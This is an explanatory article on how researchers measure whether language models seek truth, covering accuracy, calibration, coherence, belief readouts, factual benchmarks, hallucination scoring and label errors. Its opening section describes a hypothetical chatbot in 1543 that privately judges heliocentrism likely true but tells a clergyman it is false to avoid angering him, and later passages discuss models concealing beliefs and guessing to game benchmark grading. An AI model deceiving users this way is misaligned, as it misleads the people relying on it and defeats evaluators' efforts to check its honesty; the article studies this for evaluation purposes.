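# Judging whether a language model seeks truth: accuracy, calibration, consistency and belief updating

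## What it means for a language model to seek truth

A large language model is a computer program that engineers train on a very large body of text to produce text, which in most products means replies to a user's questions. People consult these models on medicine, law, history and current events, often with no easy way of checking the replies, so it matters in practice whether the replies are true. Researchers have several ways of scoring this. Truth-seeking is a further property that concerns how a model arrives at its answers. A model **seeks truth** to the extent that it forms and revises beliefs in ways that tend to make them truer, which includes challenging beliefs it acquired in training.

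A single answer, true or false, is weak evidence of whether a language model seeks truth. The model may give a true answer only by repeating a sentence that appeared in thousands of its training documents, and it may reach a false one even after weighing the available evidence carefully.

### A question asked in 1543

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, an essay from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, explains truth-seeking with an invented case. In 1543, just after Copernicus has published his book, a user asks a chatbot in Latin whether he is right about heliocentrism, the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. The chatbot was trained largely on church text, and it writes out some reasoning before it answers. The essay gives three versions of what might follow.

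In the dishonest version, the model's reasoning is that heliocentrism is probably correct, but that the user is a clergyman who would probably get angry to hear it. The reply is that heliocentrism is false. In the honest but deferential version, the reasoning is that heliocentrism is false because it contradicts the Pope's announcements, and the reply is the same. In the truth-seeking version, the reasoning also starts from the conflict with the Pope, but it ranks astronomical observation above the Pope as a source, notes that heliocentrism explains past data better, and considers the theory's predictive power. The reply is that heliocentrism might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

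The dishonest model and the deferential one give identical answers, so an evaluator who reads only the answers cannot tell them apart. An evaluator with a modern answer key would mark both wrong, while one in 1543 using an answer key from the Church would mark both right and give the truth-seeking reply a lower mark.

The case is easy for a modern reader, who knows which belief turned out to be correct. In general, a model should not reject everything it learned in training, since most of what an encyclopedia contains is correct and a model that disputed all of it would be wrong far more often than one that deferred. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* raises this difficulty. One remedy is to count a change of belief as truth-seeking only when it moves towards the truth, but that requires a definition of truth. The essay considers predictive power, agreement with some fundamental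 reality, and surviving attempts at falsification, and concludes that all of them are hard to apply at scale outside fields such as mathematics. It instead lists seven ways of failing to seek truth, including confirmation bias and sycophancy, and looks for a measure of each. The definition above still refers to truth but applies to a model's tendency, so one lucky or unlucky change of mind is not enough to show whether the model seeks truth.

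### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

Three other properties lie close to truth-seeking, and a model can have any of them without it.

| Property | A model has it to the extent that | To check it, an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | its answers are correct | the correct answers |
| Honesty | it says what it believes | some reading of its belief other than the answer itself |
| Calibration | its probabilities match frequencies, so that claims it puts at 70% prove true 70% of the time | its probabilities and the correct answers |
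| Truth-seeking | it forms and revises beliefs in ways that tend to make them truer | a matter of dispute |

A present-day model that answers "yes" to the question about Copernicus is accurate, but an evaluator learns almost nothing about its methods from that answer, because nearly all modern text agrees. The deferential model of 1543 is honest but wrong. Calibration doesn't show that a model seeks truth either. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a model that gives rain a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated, even if it weighs no evidence about any particular day. A model can also seek truth and be wrong. If the astronomical tables of 1543 had been bad enough, the model that ranked observation above the Pope might have reached the wrong theory by sound methods.

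Not all writers use these terms in the same way. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) call AI truthful if its output matches the real world, and honest if it does not "intentionally" assert what departs from its beliefs in pursuit of reward. They reserve "truth-seeking" for weighing evidence and discovering new findings, and they doubt that any single metric captures it. Anthropic, by contrast, calls a model "truthful" when it sincerely asserts only what it believes, which the table calls honesty. Anyone who reads that a model is "truthful" therefore has to find out whether its makers tested accuracy or honesty.

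### Who asks for truth-seeking models

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed in accordance with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, a truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This definition covers accuracy and part of calibration, but it covers belief revision, if at all, only through the phrase "scientific inquiry".

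The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed in December with guidance for the agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It repeats the definition and requires agencies to request certain documents from vendors, including the developer's summary of a model's training, risks and test scores. Agencies may also request benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous versus straightforward questions, but the guidance doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing score. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal and security site Lawfare, criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

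Developers have also adopted truth-seeking as an aim. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists "Seek the truth together" among the principles of the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company intends for its Claude models, describes honesty as partly a matter of "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself". It also asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where official scientific or government bodies disagree, a situation similar to the case of 1543. The constitution's account of honesty does not include a way to measure any of this. Evaluators must therefore choose how to test whether a model meets such a standard, and their choice depends on what they can observe.

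### What an evaluator can measure

Evaluators can discuss a model's "beliefs" without deciding whether a program can believe anything. A **stated belief** is the probability that a model gives to a claim, or that a reader takes it to give, with no assumption about what goes on inside the model. For example, He and colleagues use a second model, which they call a judge, to read the first model's output and rate the confidence it expresses from 0 to 1. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, also infer beliefs from a model's inputs and outputs. They require the answers to be consistent as well, because a model that answered at random might appear to hold a view if tested on only a few questions.

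A drawback of this approach is that a model's stated belief depends on which text the evaluator reads. In the dishonest version of the 1543 case, an evaluator who reads the final answer will record a stated belief in heliocentrism near 0%, while one who reads the reasoning will record a belief well above 50%. Evaluators should therefore specify which text they used.

To score beliefs against the world, an evaluator needs **ground truth**, meaning an answer or outcome that people accept as correct. A **labelled question** is one whose correct answer the evaluator has. An **outcome measure** is a score that compares a model's answers with ground truth. The simplest is accuracy, here meaning the share of questions the model answers correctly. When the answers are probabilities, a common choice is the **Brier score**, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome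 (1 if the claim proves true, 0 if it proves false). Lower is better. A score of 0.25 requires no knowledge, because a model that assigns 50% to every claim always has a gap of 0.5.

A **process measure** scores how beliefs fit together or change, and an evaluator can compute it without knowing the right answers. One example is a measure of **coherence**, which is whether a set of stated probabilities obeys the laws of probability. A model that gives 70% to rain tomorrow and 50% to no rain tomorrow is incoherent whether or not it rains, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100%.

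Ward and colleagues measured a simple property related to coherence, separately from accuracy. They asked models about linked statements, such as that birds have wings, that a blackbird is a bird, and that blackbirds have wings. They counted a set as a test only if the model accepted the first two statements, and they scored the model as coherent on that set if it also accepted the third. The scoring doesn't use an answer key, so a model that accepted that all fish are warm-blooded, that a trout is a fish, and that trout are warm-blooded would pass.

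Other process measures track how a model's belief changes over time. He et al. compare the belief a model expresses at the start of its output with the one it expresses at the end, after extended reasoning or after reading new evidence. They check across many questions whether the starting belief predicts the direction of the change. If models regularly end up more confident in whatever they first leaned towards, something other than evidence is influencing their beliefs. An evaluator can detect this pattern without knowing the correct answer to any of the questions.

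Calibration is an outcome measure by the definitions here. People often group it with process measures because it concerns how a model expresses confidence, which seems like an intellectual habit. But to check it, an evaluator has to collect the claims to which a model assigned 70% confidence and count how many were true, which requires labels. Evaluators therefore cannot fall back on calibration where no answer key exists.

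### Why evaluators disagree

Advocates of outcome measures argue that only comparison with known truths can show that beliefs are true. A set of false beliefs can also be coherent and steadily revised. A model trained only on church texts could answer every question about the heavens consistently, adjust its views smoothly with each new papal letter, and still be wrong about the Earth. Comparing its answers with the observed positions of the planets would expose the error, but checking them against one another would not.

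The same people can also argue that process measures depend on labels for their credibility, because someone has to show that a good result on such a measure goes with truer beliefs. He et al. accept this, and validated their own measure on questions with available answers by checking that worse results went with worse Brier scores.

In contrast, He and colleagues argue that an outcome score does not show how a model reached its answers, or whether its method will work on questions unlike those in the test. A model that did well by recalling what it absorbed in training will be of limited use in real tasks, where people have to account for circumstances that no training document described.

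An evaluator can partly answer the objection by choosing labelled questions that a model cannot answer from memory, such as questions about events after its training data end. He and colleagues chose their test questions partly for this reason. Such questions make the case for outcome measures much stronger than a quiz on settled facts would suggest. But they don't help evaluators judge a model on questions that will never have an answer key, or whose answers will arrive only after someone has had to act. *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, a series of posts from an Anthropic fellowship project, starts from a problem in fields with such questions. It says that models can do mathematics and write code but cannot do good philosophy, or good theoretical work on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend). Philosophical arguments have no marking scheme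 comparable to checking a mathematical proof, so to judge how well a model handles them, an evaluator must either examine the process or extrapolate from scores in other subjects.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the factual question of whether a model that does well on labelled questions uses the same methods on unlabelled ones. If it does, an evaluator can test it on labelled questions and trust it on the rest. If it does not, process measures are the only direct evidence in fields without known answers, where a consistent error that passes those measures is also hardest to catch.

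## Getting a belief out of the model

Brier scores, coherence checks and measures of belief change all start from a probability that a claim is true. A language model instead assigns a probability to every **token** (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text, and the software picks one at each step. A 60% probability that the next token is "yes" is not obviously the same as 60% confidence in a claim. An evaluator therefore has to choose a **readout**, a procedure that turns a model's output into a stated belief, and different readouts of the same model can give very different numbers.

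### Four readouts

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model believes that the Nile is longer than the Amazon. The table shows invented results from applying the four common readouts to this claim.

| Readout | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First token | Ask for "yes" or "no" and compare their probabilities as the first token of the reply | "yes" 0.60, "no" 0.20, other tokens 0.20, so the belief is 0.60/0.80 = 75% |
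| Stated probability | Ask the model to write a probability, as a number or a phrase | 90% |
| Sample share | Ask 16 times in new conversations and count the answers | 16 of 16 "yes", so 100% |
| Judge rating | Let the model answer at length, and have a second model rate the confidence of the text | 80% |

The first-token readout takes little compute, is fine-grained, and doesn't require the model to describe its own confidence. But evaluators often cannot use it on commercial models. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, list OpenAI's and Anthropic's services among those that return no token probabilities. The first token may also not match the answer that follows it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the option with the highest first-token probability to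 the option chosen in the written reply. On opinion questions, the two differed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% for the largest, partly because the models refused to answer in their written replies. Those models are old, but a similar problem arises with models that reason before answering, because first-token probabilities do not measure the answer that such a model eventually reaches (*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, 2026).

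An evaluator can ask almost any model to state a probability, before or after it reasons. The prompt can also ask for a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt with ten options, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Stated numbers tend to be coarse. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3-32B how confident it was in classifying the sentiment of short texts, it used only eight different values, and over half of its answers were exactly 95%. A small change of belief may not show up on such a scale. Where token probabilities are available, weighting each possible digit by its probability gives finer values. This raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 per dataset to at least 630.

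Stated probabilities are also often too high, according to earlier work cited in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), and they depend on how the answer is worded. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave models correct answers to trivia questions, each in two accepted forms. The models were 0.11 more confident in the dataset's standard form than in the first listed alternative. Across all the paper's question sets, models gave a correct answer only 0.06 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question.

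Sample shares work on closed models and reflect any reasoning that comes before each answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared them on factual questions with two readouts that ask a model to assess one answer, through a stated probability or through the probability of the token "True". Correct answers scored higher than wrong ones at a rate of 0.825 with sample shares, 0.559 with stated probabilities and 0.596 with the "True" token, where guessing would give 0.5. However, sampling takes more computation, and the estimates are imprecise. Sixteen samples allow only 17 possible values, and when the underlying share is 50% the estimate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

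A more basic objection is that variation between samples may not reflect uncertainty. The method assumes, as Matta and colleagues state, that a model gives each answer with a frequency equal to its degree of belief in that answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls, but described the distribution correctly when asked. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found a similar gap in a small open model, which put a probability of 0.678 on heads for a coin whose stated chance of heads was 0.005. Evaluators should therefore be wary of treating 16 identical answers out of 16 as proof that a model is certain. These results don't show that sample shares fail for factual beliefs, however, because imitating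 a random process is a different task from answering a factual question.

A language model acting as a judge can rate text that contains no number, including unfinished reasoning, which is why He, Shirado and colleagues used a judge in *Martingale Score*. The rating depends on the judge as well as the model being tested. Wang and colleagues had a model read replies and report which option each one gave. It was right 35% of the time without examples, and 99% after they trained it on about 1,000 labelled replies. Rating confidence is probably harder. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models attach higher numbers to hedging words than people do, so a judge may rate a cautious reply as more confident than a human reader would. Evaluators should compare a sample of the ratings with human ones and check whether a second judge agrees.

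### Why there is no standard choice

Studies disagree about which readout is best. According to *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), earlier work found that the ranking of token-based and stated confidence varies across models and tasks. Kim and Kang show that the ranking also depends on how token probabilities are computed. They took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text placed before each answer when computing the probability of its tokens. They kept the answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same.

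Answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. On the right-over-wrong measure that Matta and colleagues used, stated confidence scored 0.702, while token probability scored 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the full prompt. The choice of prompt can therefore change which method scores higher, so a report of token probability is incomplete without it. Kim and Kang recommend using the prompt under which the model will use the score.

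A model's stated confidence may also be only weakly related to the token probability of its answer. In one experiment, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that token probability explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence.

### A statement and its negation

Li, He and Li (2026) show in *Beyond Calibration* how much the readout matters for coherence. They tested whether the probabilities that two systems assign to a statement and its negation add up to one. The first system was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model run with its reasoning mode off. The second was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers a question with a probability instead of text.

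Li and colleagues used 160 items from two public datasets. In 100 items, the task is to say whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. In the other 60, the task is to answer a research question with "yes", "no" or "maybe", based on passages from a medical paper. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, and they stated this in every prompt. For each label, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. A tenth question asked which label applies. Three labels on 160 items give 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

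The violation is how far the probabilities of the statement and its negation are from adding up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which is a violation of 0.3.

| | Qwen3.8-27B, first token | Qwen3.8-27B, stated | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average violation | 0.293 | 0.122 | 0.064 |
| Average of *s* + *n* − 1 | −0.264 | +0.054 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with a violation above 0.1 | 66.5% | 11.9% | 19.0% |
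| Pairs with "no" to both | 196 | 10 | 1 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 4 | 47 | 31 |

Qwen3.8-27B appears to tend towards rejecting both a statement and its negation when judged by its first-token probabilities, but to lean towards accepting both when judged by the probabilities it states for the same questions. For the entailment label, for example, its first-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for the statement and 0.42 for the negation, which total 0.53 rather than 1. Li and colleagues infer that the incoherence comes partly from the readout. Matta and colleagues make the general point that a violation can come from incoherent beliefs or from a readout that misrepresents them.

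The stated probabilities also look better than they otherwise might because they are so coarse. 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05, which add up to exactly one. When the stated probabilities did not add up to one, they tended to be off by a lot.

Jev's advantage over the first-token readout held up in several checks. A system that answers near 0 or 1 has little room for error, so Li and colleagues separately compared the two systems on 253 pairs where they gave the statement similar probabilities. On those pairs, Jev's violation was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257. Excluding labels whose negation is a double negative, such as "not contradiction", widened the gap.

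But Jev was not coherent either. When asked about the three labels one at a time, it gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, instead of 1. Its yes/no probability for a label also differed by 0.09 on average from its probability for the same label in the multiple-choice question, so if an evaluator mixes question formats, the difference between them will look like a change of belief.

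The study covers only one language model without reasoning, and Li and colleagues cite other work in which GPT-5 satisfied this rule almost perfectly. A system that always gives 1/3 to a label and 2/3 to its negation would pass the test, even though its answers contain no information about which labels are correct.

### The noise floor

Even a model with coherent beliefs would show some violation if its answers varied slightly between identical requests. The **noise floor** is the average violation that this variation alone would produce. To estimate it, Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and computed, for each pair,

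|(*s*₁ + *n*₁) − (*s*₂ + *n*₂)| / √2,

where the subscripts mark the first and second run. The floor is the average of these values. The division by √2 is there because the difference between two equally noisy sums varies √2 times as much as one sum does. It is exact for independent, normally distributed noise and approximate otherwise.

Here is an invented example with two claims.

| | First run | Second run | Violation in first run | Noise |
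|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 0.70 + 0.36 = 1.06 | 0.68 + 0.35 = 1.03 | 0.06 | 0.03/√2 = 0.021 |
| Claim B | 0.20 + 0.83 = 1.03 | 0.22 + 0.82 = 1.04 | 0.03 | 0.01/√2 = 0.007 |
| Average | | | 0.045 | 0.014 |

The violation is about three times the floor. Two claims are far too few to support a conclusion, but the same ratio across several hundred claims would be hard to attribute to repeat noise.

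Jev's floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its violation of 0.064. Repeating 20 items gave a floor of 0.006 for Qwen's first-token readout, compared with a violation of 0.293. Li and colleagues did not repeat the stated-probability questions, so there is no floor to compare with the figure of 0.122.

The repeated prompts are identical, so a low floor does not rule out sensitivity to wording. "Not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event, but Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average. This difference is nearly as large as Jev's negation violation. Li and colleagues accept that part of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording. In Matta and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing a question changed the sample share by 0.163 on average.

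The same reasoning applies to changes in belief. If a model's answer moves from 60% to 64% after it reads new evidence, but its answers also vary by four points without new evidence, the evaluator has not detected an update.

### Separate sessions or a shared one

An evaluator who asks related questions has to decide whether the model can see its earlier answers. Asking each question in a new conversation tests whether the model's probabilities fit together when it has no chance to reconcile them. If the questions share a conversation, a model that has written 70% for rain can get 30% for no rain by subtraction. This tests only whether the model stays consistent within a conversation, though that matters to a user who asks several questions in a row. Errors can also carry over from earlier answers to later ones. Ward and colleagues found that in some contexts a model's truthfulness mirrored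 that of its earlier answers in the conversation.

Li and colleagues tried both arrangements with Jev, sending the ten questions about an item either separately or in a single request. The violation was 0.064 either way, and the answers shifted no more than they did between identical requests. This may not hold for chat models, which write one answer after another and can draw on earlier ones. Repeated questions used to estimate a sample share or a noise floor should always be asked in separate sessions, because a model that sees its first answer may copy it.

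### Whether models have beliefs

All four readouts rely on a model's output, which may differ from what the model represents internally. The dishonest chatbot of 1543, which reasons that heliocentrism is probably right and then denies it, is an extreme case. *Hearsay or Fact?* describes a milder case from earlier research, in which the confidence that a model's explanations convey to users differs from the model's internal probabilities. Some researchers try to avoid relying on the output by using probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. According to Li and colleagues, one such method looks for a signal that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to about one. But a signal can satisfy that rule without driving the model's answers, so a probe needs validation too.

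Behaviourists reply that belief is a matter of what a system does. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people predict what a raccoon will do using the ordinary logic of belief, so they might as well call its inner state a belief. The researchers treated belief as a matter of degree, depending on properties such as logical consistency and sensitivity to new information. They tested models with about 100 million parameters, tiny by present standards. Consistency across paraphrases was below 70%, and the researchers concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

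Ward and colleagues also take this view, and follow the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's proposal that a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms it when asked. They concede that answers to questions give a narrow picture of belief, and that a model that is consistent when answering questions may not be consistent in other settings.

The behaviourist reply lets an evaluator proceed without a theory of what happens inside the network, but no single measurement settles what the model believes. If a model's first-token probabilities favour "yes" and its written answer is "no", its behaviour is inconsistent, and a behaviourist should say that it has no definite belief on the matter. A model might also conceal what it believes. An evaluator who suspects this has to compare the model's behaviour across settings, for example by checking its reasoning against its final answer, or its stated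 odds against the choices it makes when it acts.

### A short protocol

1. Choose the readout before seeing any results, and match it to how people will use the model. Record the full prompt, the sampling settings and whether questions share a session. If a judge rates the text, record the judge model and its instructions too.
2. Ask every question at least twice in separate sessions, and paraphrase some of the questions.
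3. Report the noise floor next to each score. Do not count a violation or a change of belief near the floor as a finding.
4. Run a second readout on at least part of the test. If the conclusion changes, report both results, and do not attribute either one to the model's beliefs alone.

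## Scoring answers against known truths

The most direct way to test whether a model's beliefs are true is to ask it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. The evaluator needs only the model's final answers, not probabilities.

### The case for relying on accuracy

People seek truth in order to have true beliefs, so someone who is wrong about most things has a bad method, even if they read widely, change their opinions gradually and never contradict themselves. Likewise, if a language model keeps giving false answers to questions people can check, they have little reason to trust it on questions they can't.

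Outcome measures are also the only scores that depend on facts outside the model. A consistently wrong model can pass a coherence check, but a model is very unlikely to give the correct birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, 24 June 1896, unless it has information about him.

Accuracy is easy to compare and hard to dispute. Two evaluators who disagree about what rational belief revision requires can still agree that 70 correct answers out of 100 are better than 60. He and colleagues checked even their process measure against an outcome score.

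### How evaluators build a factual test

TruthfulQA, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from 2021, uses questions likely to lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models at first did worse on it because they repeated misconceptions more often, but that even larger models later reversed the trend. TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest because the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. One of its multiple-choice versions lists the correct options first, which inflates the score of any model that favours early options. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports that a Qwen model got a perfect score in an early run with this fault.

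SimpleQA, which OpenAI released with *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), consists of 4,326 short questions with short answers, on subjects from geography to television. A second language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o and Claude, among the best models at the time, answered less than half of the questions correctly.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong labels in this set and many repetitive questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They kept one question per source document, which left 3,095, and removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664. Dropping questions whose web publishers restrict AI companies' use of their pages left 1,855, and thinning out over-represented topics and answer types left 1,218. After they deleted or corrected answers on which sources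 conflicted, 1,073 questions remained, and they kept the 1,000 hardest.

They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range. For example, the listed longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, but any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4, so a two-point difference between models can depend on a grading rule.

When Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions for SimpleQA Verified, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. A model's score therefore does not estimate how often it errs in ordinary use, and comparisons with other models are unfair to those three. Later models have improved quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

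*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) automated the writing of questions. Its software drew 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering, and revised or discarded ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the software narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

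### Knowing, guessing and declining to answer

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40. The second guesses, with a 25% chance of being right each time, so on average it gets 10 more right and 30 wrong.

| | Guesser | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
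| Score with one point off per error | 40 | 60 |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 70% | 75% |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For the abstaining model, these shares are 60% and 100%, so its F-score is 75%.

Both models can answer the same 60 questions, but the guesser scores ten points higher on accuracy, even though it also asserts 30 falsehoods. A model's success on those 60 questions, such as recalling an obscure date, mostly reflects what was in its training text. Its behaviour on the 40 it cannot answer is more informative about whether it seeks truth, because it shows whether the model declines to answer or invents something.

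*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that right-or-wrong grading helps explain why models still **hallucinate**, or produce plausible falsehoods. Under such grading, an answer with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Tuning models to do well on such tests therefore tends to produce models that guess.

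The first half of their theory concerns the initial training on text, which they expect to produce errors even if the text contains none. Take a mixture in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Use the model to sort them, by calling a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

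share of errors in the model's own output ≥ 2 × (share of the mixture sorted wrongly) − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, and *δ* measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after initial training. The factor of 2 is there because errors make up only half of the mixture. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is about 0.003. If a model sorted 20% of the mixture wrongly and *δ* were 0.01, at least 39% of the birthdays it produced would be wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a date that appears only once in the training text is hard to tell from an invented one. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% wrong.

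Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of one point, 75% gives three (the paper prints two, which is a slip), and 90% gives nine. An evaluator can repeat the test at several thresholds and check whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises. The theory shows that current scoring rewards guessing, but Kalai and colleagues did not run an experiment to show that different scoring would produce models that hallucinate less.

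AA-Omniscience scores a model by subtracting the percentage of questions it answers wrongly from the percentage it answers correctly, and tells models to answer only if they are confident. When the benchmark launched in 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions, or 81% of those it did not get right. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but had the highest score, 4.8.

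Scores have since risen a lot. The highest accuracy reached 57% in the spring of 2026 and 65% in the summer, according to Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on the new set, but Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. Figures marked "about" in this table are calculated from published figures, and the rest are published.

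| | Net score | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |

Which model did better depends on the penalty for errors. Claude Fable 5.1 leads by nine points with no penalty, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads if the penalty is above roughly half a point per error.

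Penalizing wrong answers has weaknesses too. A model that declined every question would have a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth of 36 models at launch. A model can even more easily lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer, because Artificial Analysis defines that rate as the share of non-correct replies, including refusals, that are wrong. In the summer of 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but this very small model was not among the leaders on net score or accuracy.

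Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes the opposite approach because it wants to measure knowledge. Models differed widely in how often they declined SimpleQA Verified questions, from 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page explains that in August 2026 it began telling models to give their best guess, with no penalty for being wrong. The average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. This makes accuracy scores more comparable, but it removes the behaviour most relevant to truth-seeking, which is declining to answer. An evaluator who can run the test twice should use both instructions, to measure what the model knows and whether it admits when it doesn't know.

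### Memorised and leaked answers

A model can answer a factual question correctly because the fact was in its training text, or because the test question and its answer were there, which is called **contamination**. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience are meant to measure knowledge of facts, but contamination makes a score misleading even as a measure of knowledge.

One way to check whether models were trained on a benchmark's questions is to keep some of them private. Artificial Analysis publishes only part of AA-Omniscience. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. If developers had widely trained on the public questions, the public scores should have been higher. One or two models could still have been trained on them without noticeably changing the average. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct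 is contaminated on another benchmark, SimpleQA Verified.

Keeping test questions private does not stop a model from answering them through ordinary memorisation. The facts behind the questions come from published sources, so they may appear many times in the training data even if the test does not. The usual remedy is to ask about events that happened after training ended.

### Wrong labels

If five of the 100 labels in a test's answer key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95, and a model that has learned to reproduce the key scores 100. Errors of this size hardly matter when the best model scores 50, but they can determine the ranking when several models score above 90.

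*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) lists several audits that found errors in widely used tests, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions. In one audit of tests that require writing database queries, correcting the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of methods.

Evaluators cannot recheck every label by hand, so they need a way to find suspicious ones. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity benchmarks when at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. Of the flagged questions that were checked, 23.8% had wrong labels. Such agreement is a good reason to check a label, but not enough to change it, because the models may all be making the same mistake.

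Long answers are harder to grade because they contain many claims and no answer key covers them all. Automatic tools split an answer into claims and search the web for evidence. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people checked 300 claims labelled by such tools. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from one tool, VeriScore, but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. A model that makes correct but obscure claims may therefore score lower than it deserves.

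### Revising the key

A label can also be wrong in a way that careful checking would not reveal, as the Church's label for heliocentrism was in 1543. A fixed answer key cannot reward a model for correcting a shared error like this. Accuracy is still a sound way to rank models overall, because such labels are probably rare. Nobody expects to overturn the birth date of Mohammed Racim, for example, and a model that is ahead of its time on a handful of questions should still do well on the rest.

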